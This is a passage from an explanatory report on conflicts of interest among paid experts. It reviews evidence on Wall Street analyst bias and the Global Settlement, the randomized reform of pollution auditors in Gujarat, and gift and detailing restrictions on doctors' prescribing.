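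*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) reached a more favorable conclusion about the reforms as a whole. According to GAO, it found that before the reforms, analysts were more likely to recommend buying a company's shares if their employer had recently underwritten its securities. This difference largely disappeared afterward, although affiliated analysts still issued fewer unfavorable ratings. The study may have found less remaining bias than Larocque's because its data ended in 2004 and did not include merger advice.

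*Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, found that before the new rules, an underwriting relationship raised the odds of a favorable rating by 50%. For example, if other analysts rated two in three stocks favorably, affiliated analysts would have rated three in four favorably. This difference also largely disappeared once the rules took effect.

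Comparisons with Britain and Australia, where the Settlement had no direct effect, suggest that it reduced bias around mergers too. The relative optimism of analysts whose employers were advising on a merger fell significantly more in the United States after the Settlement than in those countries, when measured over the 180 days surrounding the merger announcement. The evidence is mixed for the 90 days before the announcement.

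### Punishment, separation and new staff

The 12 banks were punished and given new structural rules at the same time, so these comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The industry rules provide a partial test because they banned many of the same practices without punishing anyone. Larocque and her coauthors call those rules "largely ineffective" at the large banks that had escaped sanctions. The much larger effect at the sanctioned banks must therefore have come mainly from the punishment, the Settlement's stricter terms, or both.

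Larocque and her coauthors emphasize punishment, which gave the sanctioned banks more to lose from biased research. Madureira offers two possible reasons. Each settling bank had signed a detailed record of its misconduct, which regulators could use against it in a later case. Regulators also watched the biggest firms most closely, so a sanctioned bank that broke the rules again faced a greater risk of punishment than a smaller competitor.

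People interviewed by GAO doubted that separation could remove the conflict entirely. A bank may still pay analysts out of its overall profits, to which investment banking can contribute a great deal. This gives analysts a reason to avoid upsetting banking clients, even without pressure from bankers. Analysts and bankers can also talk outside the office. One bank admitted that its electronic firewall had failed to block messages between the two departments for nearly nine months. Still, two of the independent monitors who checked the banks' compliance suggested in their reports that separate offices reminded staff that analysts and bankers weren't supposed to talk.

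Replacing staff also seems to have mattered. The bias that remained at sanctioned banks just after the Settlement appeared to come from analysts who already worked there, while analysts hired later showed none. Both groups worked under the same pay rules and threat of punishment, so neither safeguard explains the difference. The longer-serving analysts may have stayed loyal to old clients, or may have sincerely believed their own optimistic ratings, as the agents on a flat fee seem to have done in the company sale experiment.

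But hiring new analysts was not enough to reduce bias, since new analysts at the other banks were biased too. Larocque and her coauthors think the sanctioned banks changed their culture, hiring or training. This seems plausible. If they are right, part of the Settlement's effect took years to appear and depended on managers who wanted less biased research. An organization that copied only the separate offices and reporting lines should not expect to reduce bias by 81%.

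Inspections did not reveal the difference in behavior between the two groups of banks. From 2005 to 2010, regulators carried out 791 routine examinations under the industry rules and found deficiencies, mostly technical, in 309. SEC staff and officials at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which had replaced the two older industry regulators in 2007, told GAO that such results showed the reforms were working. Yet Larocque and her coauthors found strong bias at large unsanctioned banks in the same years. Examiners can check whether a report contains the required disclosure, but detecting an overly favorable rating requires a comparison with other analysts' ratings.

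### New rating scales and old forecasts

Some of the apparent improvement in ratings came from relabeling. Before the reforms, investors reacted to a "hold" from a large bank as bad news, and Madureira infers that analysts were using it for stocks they thought investors should sell. After the reforms, investors reacted this way only to the large banks' openly unfavorable ratings. The change would have helped investors who took "hold" literally, but would have done little for those who already read it as "sell". Smaller firms still seemed to be disguising their "sell" ratings.

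Many firms also replaced a five-level rating scale with a three-level one, removing "strong buy" and "strong sell." *Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response* (Tseng and Wilson, 2019) found that optimism around mergers and share offerings fell mainly at firms that made this change. All but one of the 12 sanctioned banks did so right after the reforms, so the effect of the new scale at those banks is very hard to separate from that of the other measures. Larocque and her coauthors report that the change of scale does not explain their results.

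After "strong buy" disappeared, analysts often labeled their favorite stocks "top picks" instead. Institutional Investor describes a study of 3,563 top picks issued by 113 firms between 1999 and 2016. Top picks were more likely than ordinary buy ratings to go to banking clients, which looks like affiliation bias under a new label. But they were also more valuable to investors, so favoring clients did not always mean bad advice. The bad top picks were more likely to reflect the bank's strategic interests. Professional investors tended to avoid the bad ones, but small investors did not.

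Studies of analysts' earnings forecasts have produced less consistent results. Among the studies GAO reviewed, Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that analysts overestimated companies' earnings less after the Settlement, while Guan and colleagues found that the forecasts of investment banks' analysts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. A reform could therefore appear to succeed or fail depending on whether researchers measured ratings or forecasts, and on whether they measured the forecasts' bias or accuracy.

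Ratings and forecasts can diverge because a forecast is much easier to check. Companies report their earnings every few months, and an analyst whose forecasts are repeatedly too high will look incompetent. A rating includes a judgment about what those earnings are worth, which nobody can check as directly. For example, an analyst might forecast earnings of $2 a share and believe the stock is worth 15 times that, or $30. If it trades at $40, an honest rating would be "sell," but the analyst can please a banking client by rating it "buy" while leaving the accurate forecast unchanged.

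Barniv and colleagues, whose work GAO reviewed, used analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate what each stock was worth. In the 1990s, analysts tended to give better ratings to stocks that looked worse by this measure. The relationship weakened after a 2000 rule stopped companies from giving selected analysts private information, and it reversed after the Settlement and the industry rules. Chen and Chen found a similar improvement after Rule 2711. Both teams had to assume that analysts valued stocks the way the researchers' models did. Still, the results suggest that much of the bias entered when analysts turned forecasts into ratings, so studies of forecasts alone would have missed it.

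### Lost analysts and reduced coverage

Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* discusses the leading analysts who left the banks after the Settlement. Their departure could have made research worse, which would fit Guan and colleagues' finding of less accurate forecasts. It could also have made research less biased, since the remaining bias at the sanctioned banks appeared to come from analysts who had been there before the Settlement.

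Critics worry more about companies that analysts no longer cover. Freewritings' *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement* (2025) quotes SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda as saying it was "not a coincidence" that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. The argument is reasonable because research on a small company earns a bank little if few investors trade the company's shares, and the Settlement made it harder to cover the cost from banking fees. Some investors might prefer a biased report to no research at all if they can allow for the bias.

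The timing alone does not show that the Settlement caused the decline. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, cites a 2022 SEC staff study that confirmed the shrinking coverage, but he attributes it to various factors. Neither he nor Uyeda estimates how much research would have survived without the Settlement.

### Ten banks and a toy retailer

In 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us was planning to sell shares to the public, and banks competed to manage the sale. FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million in December 2014 for using their analysts to solicit this work and for offering favorable research. Citigroup, Credit Suisse and Goldman Sachs, which had all signed the Settlement, were among those fined $5 million each.

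No analyst had attended the bankers' sales meetings, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014). FINRA objected instead to analysts offering their views during the competition, through which the company could learn what they were likely to say. Its enforcement chief, quoted in Fortune (2014), said the firms had rushed to reassure the company and its owners that their research was "in synch" with the bankers' pitch.

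The offering never took place, so these cases cannot show how biased the published research would have been, but the incentive still existed at several sanctioned banks seven years after the Settlement. The fines were also far smaller than those of 2003, when Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $110 million and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney $400 million. If fear of punishment had produced much of the earlier improvement, a $5 million fine would have done little to sustain it.

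### The end of the Settlement

Regulators, courts and Congress loosened the restrictions gradually. In 2009 the banks asked a federal court to remove most of the terms that duplicated industry rules, and the SEC agreed. The court approved all but one of the changes in March 2010. It refused to let analysts and bankers discuss market and industry trends without a chaperone, because such discussions would undermine the separation between the two groups.

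In 2012, Congress loosened the general rules through the JOBS Act, which let analysts take a larger part in smaller companies' share offerings but kept the restrictions on analysts' pay. *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* (Dambra, Field and colleagues, 2018) found that the affected analysts then published more optimistic and less accurate research on those companies. This is evidence that contact during offerings can bias analysts even when rules restrict their pay.

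In 2015, FINRA replaced the older industry rules with Rule 2241, which the SEC approved. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from soliciting banking business. Firms must also maintain barriers between the two groups and manage any material conflict that could affect research, including conflicts unrelated to investment banking. The rule does not require separate offices or chaperones in the way the Settlement did, so each firm has more freedom to decide how to keep the two groups apart.

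The banks relied on this rule when they asked in June and December 2025 to end the Settlement's remaining requirements. On December 5, 2025, the SEC agreed that ending them was in the public interest (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The federal court in New York then approved the change.

The banks argued that the chaperone requirement restricted harmless contact. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) gives some of their examples, such as a banker silently listening to an analyst's call with a company's management, or telling an analyst that an investor would like an introduction. These seem less dangerous than a banker discussing a rating, but even a silent banker on a call can remind an analyst how much the client matters.

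Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* on December 21 under the headline "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again." According to Cook's reply, Levitt considered the other rules inadequate and particularly wanted to keep the chaperones. He had earlier told Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* that the Settlement would mean little without a complete separation of research from investment banking, a view consistent with his objection to weakening its barriers.

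Cook replied that the Settlement was always meant to be temporary and covered only a few firms, while Rule 2241 also applies to more than 250 others. He pointed out that analysts at both sanctioned and unsanctioned firms had broken the rules over the same share offering, apparently the Toys "R" Us one. The Settlement had not prevented the misconduct, and FINRA had used its own rules to punish it. He added that no enforcement case over research since 2003 had relied on the Settlement.

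Cook is right that the Settlement did not stop every abuse, but counting enforcement cases cannot show whether Rule 2241 controls bias equally well. The best measurements show that, up to 2009, the Settlement worked and the industry rules largely failed at big banks. They predate Rule 2241, which is stricter than the rule it replaced, so they do not show that the current rule fails too. Ending the Settlement may do little harm if the sanctioned banks' new habits have lasted. But if chaperones and separate budgets were still limiting bias, it could return slowly as banks hire new analysts under looser rules.

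Researchers could test this by comparing ratings from the formerly sanctioned banks with ratings from other firms before and after the end of 2025. FINRA may complicate that comparison by changing the rules for both groups. It held a roundtable on research in January 2026, and according to its October 2026 agenda, it aims to "streamline rules consistent with applicable statutes." It was still gathering views then and had not filed a proposal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits what FINRA can change, because the Act requires safeguards against bankers' influence on analysts, including a ban on retaliation for unfavorable research.

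## A randomized reform of paid environmental auditors in Gujarat

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat used a lottery to decide which factories would come under a new system of pollution audits. They also paid independent engineers to measure the pollution again, which gave them a close estimate of the true levels to compare with the auditors' reports.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

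In 1995, farmers sued the government of Gujarat for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring polluting industries to undergo outside audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the later experiment. The audits were meant to supplement inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which had too few staff to inspect every factory.

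*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, sample air emissions and wastewater, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The scheme had some safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a factory could still switch auditors, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor find clients.

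Audit prices suggested that some auditors were not doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

Manufacturers thought the audits were useless too. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), they asked the High Court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the board had never done anything with the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to act on the reports.

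### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from a factory's boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the ordinary system, 73% of audits reported a level between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% reported a level above it.

Unlike the jump at the 5% threshold in drug trials, this bunching could have had an innocent explanation. Factories might have cut their emissions just enough to comply, or the government might have set a limit that most could barely meet. To check, Duflo and her colleagues hired staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Only 19% of these rechecks fell in the range just below the limit, and 59% were above it, so the bunching was mostly in the auditors' reports.

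A reading slightly below the limit avoided the board's scrutiny without being suspiciously low. Auditors also reported such readings for some factories whose pollution was actually far below the limit. Those factories had nothing to gain from the error, so their auditors had probably written down a plausible number without measuring, to save money.

Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the recheck would happen, so some may have run their filters only on audit days. This could explain part of the difference between audits and rechecks but is unlikely to explain most of it, because factories in the reformed system also knew the audit dates and the difference there was much smaller.

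### Four changes to the audit system

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Before the 2009 audits, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants in each region to a new audit system. The final sample had 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one.

Plants in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. This was enough to cover the cost of an average audit and leave a modest profit. The engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. The colleges audited a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

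In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

d = (auditor's reading − recheck) / standard deviation of the rechecks

They averaged d separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the rechecks on average. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

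Each part of the reform was meant to stop auditors and factories from getting around the other parts. With a higher fee but no rechecks, an auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. With rechecks but no random assignment, an auditor would still need to please the factory to be rehired. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements.

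### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system, without telling their auditors beforehand. The estimates for all pollutants together were approximately:

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
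| **Difference** | **29 points** | **5 points** |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to rechecks | 10% | 9% |
| **Difference** | **27 points** | **9 points** |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in the old system reported pollution levels 0.30 standard deviations below the rechecks on average, and the new system removed about 70% of that bias. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of particulate matter readings from audits in the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings from rechecks.

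In each year, about three in ten plants filed no audit. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to account for the kinds of plants that were missing, the estimated reduction in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

The researchers measured the plants' actual emissions about six months after the last audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.40). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

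The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and her colleagues considered those readings genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of the cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of the cases where pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

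### Why the lottery makes the evidence stronger

The 2010 court order and any change in the economy affected both groups of factories in Gujarat, whereas the heart trials before and after 2000 took place under different conditions. Because a lottery had formed the groups, the researchers also did not have to assume that both would have followed the same trend without the reform. Researchers had to make that assumption when they compared the sanctioned banks with their competitors. The groups in Gujarat could still have differed by chance, but they looked similar on nearly all the characteristics the researchers checked.

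In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, which allowed a comparison of reports by the same firm. A firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to put a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. At the sanctioned banks, by contrast, longer-serving analysts seemed to change more slowly. New incentives may work faster on auditors because an auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it, whereas an analyst may sincerely believe an optimistic rating.

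### Limits of the experiment

Duflo and her colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, with no similar jump in the old system. But they introduced the bonuses for every auditor in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. The evidence that rechecks helped is more tentative. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realized that rechecks could happen there too.

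The method also depended on repeatable pollution measurements. An engineer can return to the same pipe ten days later with the same equipment and get a reasonably comparable reading. Nobody can recheck a stock rating or a decision to continue a drug trial so directly, which makes it much harder to pay the experts who make these judgments for being accurate.

The regulator could also penalize plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Without such penalties, plants would have had less reason to respond to more accurate reports.

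The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the engineers doing the rechecks might eventually have colluded with auditors. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but called these figures tentative. The cost estimate left out some of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it did not take effect until 2015, partly because the High Court also had to approve it. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the factory nor the board's staff can choose them. Factories still pay for the audit, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL.

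By 2019 the state had not introduced independent rechecks, although the 2012 plan included them. Officials looked over the audit reports themselves instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

India's national government auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the audit reports and both the board's own inspections and continuous monitors at the factories. The public could not see the audit reports, and the state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018. CAG does not give the size or direction of the mismatches,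 so we can't tell how much false reporting had returned. The 80% reduction came from a system with rechecks, and nobody appears to have measured how much of it remained without them.

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied Gujarat's model but had not adopted it by 2019. Neither state had an existing system of outside auditors to reform. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules that require random assignment and leave audit fees to later guidelines. However, another clause lets auditors work "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the business itself). If factories can use that clause to pick their own auditors, they could easily avoid random assignment, the main safeguard.

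### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

Gujarat's current system has factories pay for their audits but not choose the auditors, on the assumption that payment alone won't bias the audit. A later laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, supports this assumption. Participants acted as auditors and judged a supplier's treatment of workers and similar practices from imperfect information. Auditors whom the supplier had both chosen and paid were more lenient, especially when the information suggested bad practices, but those it had paid and not chosen were no more lenient than the rest.

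The lenient auditors were no more likely to believe that the supplier behaved well, so they seemed to be returning a favor. The agents in the company sale, by contrast, came to believe their own side's valuation. But the auditor result comes from a laboratory experiment with small sums, and a real factory might find other ways to reward an auditor it had not chosen. Rechecks would still help catch such deals.

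Evidence from Beijing's carbon market also suggests that having companies pay their own verifiers may do limited harm by itself. For three years the city government assigned and paid the firms that verified companies' emissions reports, then made the companies pay. Researchers found no sign that companies switched to more lenient verifiers or colluded with them. But they compared the verifiers' figures only with the companies' own and had no independent measurement, so a lenient verifier who agreed with a client could have looked accurate. MIT News reports that the researchers still considered government rechecks essential wherever companies pay for verification.

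In 2012, Italy began a reform much larger than Gujarat's. Mayors had chosen the auditors who checked their towns' accounts, and the reform replaced this with a random draw. Towns switched as their auditors' terms ended, so researchers could compare those that switched earlier with those that switched later. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns' budget surpluses and debt repayments improved, with larger effects where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors. The effects also increased with the auditors' expertise, so random assignment may work less well if it sends less qualified people.

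Barone, Conti and colleagues, in *Auditors' conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse. Either result could reflect stricter auditing, since a strict auditor might push a town to improve its finances or stop it from exaggerating its surplus. The Gujarat researchers could tell these effects apart because they measured pollution independently, but the Italian comparisons rely on accounts that the auditors themselves had checked.

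## Gift bans, limits on drug sales visits and disclosure of payments

Drug companies' sales representatives visit doctors to promote their drugs, often bringing meals, small gifts and free samples. King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and influence*, put US spending on these visits, known as detailing, at $15.7 billion in 2011, or roughly $19,000 per physician. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* cites an estimate that 83% of US physicians had received gifts from industry and 28% had accepted payments for professional services.

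A lunch from a drug sales representative gives a doctor a weaker financial stake than a shareholding, because the doctor keeps the benefit whatever they prescribe afterwards. But the doctor may want to return the favor, as the lenient auditors in the laboratory experiment seemed to do, and the lunch gives the representative time to argue for the drug.

### The spread of restrictions

In 2002 the trade association PhRMA issued voluntary guidelines limiting physician gifts to less than $100. The same year, the American Medical Student Association began a campaign to keep drug companies' influence out of medical schools. In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended banning all gifts, according to *Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing* (Epstein, Asch and Barry, 2013). The share of US medical schools that banned gifts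 and on-site meals from industry rose from 13% in 2008 to 53% in 2011–12, as O’Reilly (2013) reported in *Pharma gift bans for budding doctors have long-term impact*.

Some hospitals adopted similar rules for their own doctors. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* gives the example of the University of California, Davis, whose medical staff may not accept even a pen, mug or drug sample from a representative.

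### Prescribing at 19 academic medical centers

The largest study of these rules covers 19 academic medical centers in five states that restricted sales visits between 2006 and 2012. In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) compared 2,126 physicians at these centers with 24,593 similar physicians without such rules. The data included about 16 million prescriptions for 262 drugs in eight classes, such as antidepressants and cholesterol drugs. For each physician and month, the researchers calculated each drug's market share, meaning its percentage of the physician's prescriptions in that class. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the two groups over periods of up to three years before and after the rules.

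Before the rules, promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3% and unpromoted drugs had 14.2%. The rules were associated with a decrease of 1.67 percentage points for promoted drugs (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or 8.7% of their earlier share, and an increase of 0.84 points for unpromoted drugs (0.54 to 1.14). The decrease for promoted drugs was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes, but not for diabetes drugs or antipsychotics.

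Patent expirations and new guidelines during these years affected the comparison physicians as well. But a center that bans free lunches may also be urging its doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs, and the comparison cannot rule this out. Larkin told Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, that the evidence was as definitive as possible without a randomized trial. Such a trial seems feasible, since a hospital group could draw lots to decide which of its clinics adopt a ban first, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with factories.

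Prescribing changed significantly at only nine of the 19 centers. Eleven centers limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the buildings and set up explicit ways to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of these 11, but at only one of the eight centers that lacked at least one of these measures. If the stricter policies made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

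This is fairly good evidence that strict policies work better, but it doesn't show which part of them matters. The 11 centers had all three measures, so the effect of enforcement can't be separated from that of tighter limits. Centers that enforced their rules may also have had leaders who discouraged expensive prescribing in other ways. Still, enforcement probably matters, because doctors often don't know the rules. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institutions' conflict policies.

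Larkin suspects that the gifts themselves influence doctors. Prescribing changed even though no center banned sales visits completely and the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. His explanation fits the idea that doctors return favors. But many centers also restricted representatives' access to doctors, so the change may have come from fewer or shorter conversations.

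### Doctors trained under gift restrictions

Gift rules may have effects that last beyond medical school. *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) examined what graduates of 14 US schools that had restricted gifts by 2004 prescribed in 2008 and 2009, when three new psychiatric drugs had recently reached the market. The study compared people who graduated in 2003 or 2004, under the restrictions, with people who had graduated two years before the restrictions began. Graduates of 20 schools that restricted gifts only in 2008 served as a comparison group.

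| Share of prescriptions in the drug's class | Vyvanse (stimulant) | Invega (antipsychotic) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting schools, graduates before the policy | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Restricting schools, graduates under the policy | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Comparison schools, earlier graduates | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Comparison schools, later graduates | 9.1% | 1.4% |

Vyvanse's share was 1.5 points lower among later graduates of the restricting schools but 0.8 points higher among later graduates of the comparison schools, a difference of −2.3 points. For Invega, the difference was −1.4 points. After adjusting for specialty, patients' insurance and other characteristics, King and colleagues estimated that the policy reduced the odds of prescribing Vyvanse by 56% (95% confidence interval 12% to 78%) and Invega by 75% (15% to 93%).

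The Invega estimate closely matches the unadjusted shares in the table. For Vyvanse, those shares imply a reduction in the odds of only about 29%, less than the estimate, so the size of the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. For the third drug, the antidepressant Pristiq, the estimated odds were higher under the policy, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

Many of the 14 schools had restricted gifts because of state laws or military rules, so their policies are less likely to reflect an existing distrust of drug companies among staff. But some schools may have also taught students about drug marketing when they introduced the policy, and King and colleagues could not separate the effect of this teaching from the effect of the gift rules.

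Epstein and colleagues studied conflict policies at a later stage of training, residency, when new doctors work under supervision in hospitals. They analyzed about 900,000 new antidepressant prescriptions that 1,652 psychiatrists wrote in 2009. About half of the psychiatrists had finished residency in 2001, before their programs had conflict policies, and the rest in 2008. They rated the programs' 2008 policies as minimally, moderately or maximally restrictive, based on ten features such as rules on gifts, meals and paid speaking.

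The 2008 graduates prescribed the two most heavily promoted antidepressants, Lexapro and Cymbalta, less often than the 2001 graduates did. This was true even of graduates from the least restrictive programs, so something other than strict rules was also changing. But the drop was 4.3 percentage points larger in the most restrictive programs than in the least restrictive ones, and 3.6 points larger than in the moderate ones. The 2001 graduates of all three groups had prescribed these drugs at similar rates, which suggests that the programs were not attracting different kinds of psychiatrist at that time. By 2008, though, residents who disliked drug marketing may have started to choose programs with strict policies.

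### State bans, limits and disclosure rules

By 2009 several US states had their own rules, so King and Bearman could compare bans with weaker measures. Minnesota had banned gifts worth $50 or more a year from any one company since 1993. Vermont had required companies to report payments since 2002. Both states published the still-legal payments made to individual doctors. California and Nevada required companies to follow PhRMA's code, which still allowed meals at educational presentations and educational gifts worth up to $100. Maine, West Virginia and Washington, DC only required companies to report their total marketing spending to the government, and the public could not easily see the figures.

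King and Bearman studied the first year on the market of four psychiatric drugs, using data from 2005 to 2009. The table gives the reduction in the odds that a physician prescribed the drug at all in a given month, compared with states that had no rules. (The article's abstract describes the figures for gift bans as reductions in market share, but they come from these odds.)

| State rules | Vyvanse | Cymbalta | Invega | Pristiq |
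|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift ban and public disclosure | 48% | 39% | 40% | 83% |
| Gift limits | 34% | 37% | 31% | 29% |
| Disclosure to the government only | 25% | 6% (not significant) | 18% | 25% |

The ranking is consistent with stronger rules working better, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the 19 medical centers. King and Bearman had no data from before most of the laws, so they could not rule out that doctors in the regulated states were already slower to adopt new drugs. The figures for bans also depend largely on Minnesota, because Vermont did not ban all gifts until 2009.

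King and Bearman tested whether political attitudes explained the pattern by looking at Colorado, where the legislature passed a disclosure law in 2006 but the governor vetoed it. Prescribing there was not significantly lower than in other unregulated states, although the estimates for three of the four drugs were lower. They also found that Invega prescriptions in Vermont fell by half after its 2009 ban and never recovered. This evidence is suggestive but limited to one drug in one small state.

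### Whether less promoted prescribing is better prescribing

In *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues (2017) reviewed 19 studies of doctors' contact with drug companies. Fifteen consistently linked this contact to more prescribing of the promoted drug, worse prescribing or higher costs. None measured what happened to patients, so the studies do not show whether patients benefit when a doctor switches from a promoted drug to an older one.

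Doctors who prescribed risperidone instead of Invega probably saved money with little or no harm to their patients. Risperidone is an older drug that was already available as a cheap generic. The body converts it into Invega's active ingredient, and King and Bearman cite an independent review that found the two drugs similar in effectiveness and side effects.

Vyvanse is harder to judge because it lasts longer than other stimulants and is less prone to abuse. The medical schools' gift restrictions reduced prescribing of both drugs, so they may have discouraged a useful drug along with a redundant one. King and colleagues acknowledged that such policies could slow the spread of real improvements.

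Defenders of sales visits argue that busy doctors need them to learn about new drugs. Epstein told O'Reilly that contact with companies "may have important informational benefits for physicians," even though his study supported restrictions. Bhadraj and Mangalasserri (2026) reviewed 23 sources in *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* and found that doctors with many patients and little time depend more on information from companies. In one survey they cite, 53% of US health professionals met a sales representative at least monthly, but respondents said guidelines and colleagues influenced them more.

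Some evidence suggests that limits on sales visits affect how quickly doctors adopt new drugs. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* (Medlinskiene, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2021) includes a study of 65,131 US physicians in which limits on representatives' access affected the uptake of sitagliptin, a new diabetes drug. AstraZeneca, a drug company that sends representatives to doctors, funded that study and employed two of its authors. The company therefore had an interest in the finding, though this doesn't make the finding wrong.

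How much patients lose from slower adoption depends on how much better new drugs are than existing ones. King and Bearman report that independent assessors have found little or no advantage in more than 90% of newly approved drugs. A delay therefore probably does little harm on average, but delaying one of the few drugs that are much better could do serious harm.

Doctors may also learn about the better drugs from one another. King and Bearman defined a doctor's peers as nearby doctors of the same specialty who had graduated from the same school in the same year. In their model, a doctor in a state with a gift ban would write about five Cymbalta prescriptions a year if no peers prescribed it and about ten if peers prescribed it heavily. In a state without regulation, a doctor would write about nine, and peers' prescribing made little difference. Peers had a similar but smaller effect on Vyvanse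 prescriptions in states with bans, and no meaningful effect on prescriptions of Invega or Pristiq, the two drugs with little or no advantage over older ones.

This suggests that doctors under a ban can still find out which new drugs are useful. However, only about 8% of the prescribers had an identifiable peer, and none of the four drugs was a breakthrough. Academic detailing is a more direct substitute for sales visits: someone with no drug to sell visits doctors to explain the evidence. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* describes it as an effective way to improve prescribing since the 1980s. The designers of academic detailing borrowed the one-to-one format from drug representatives, so a hospital could ban the sales pitch and keep the useful part of the visit.

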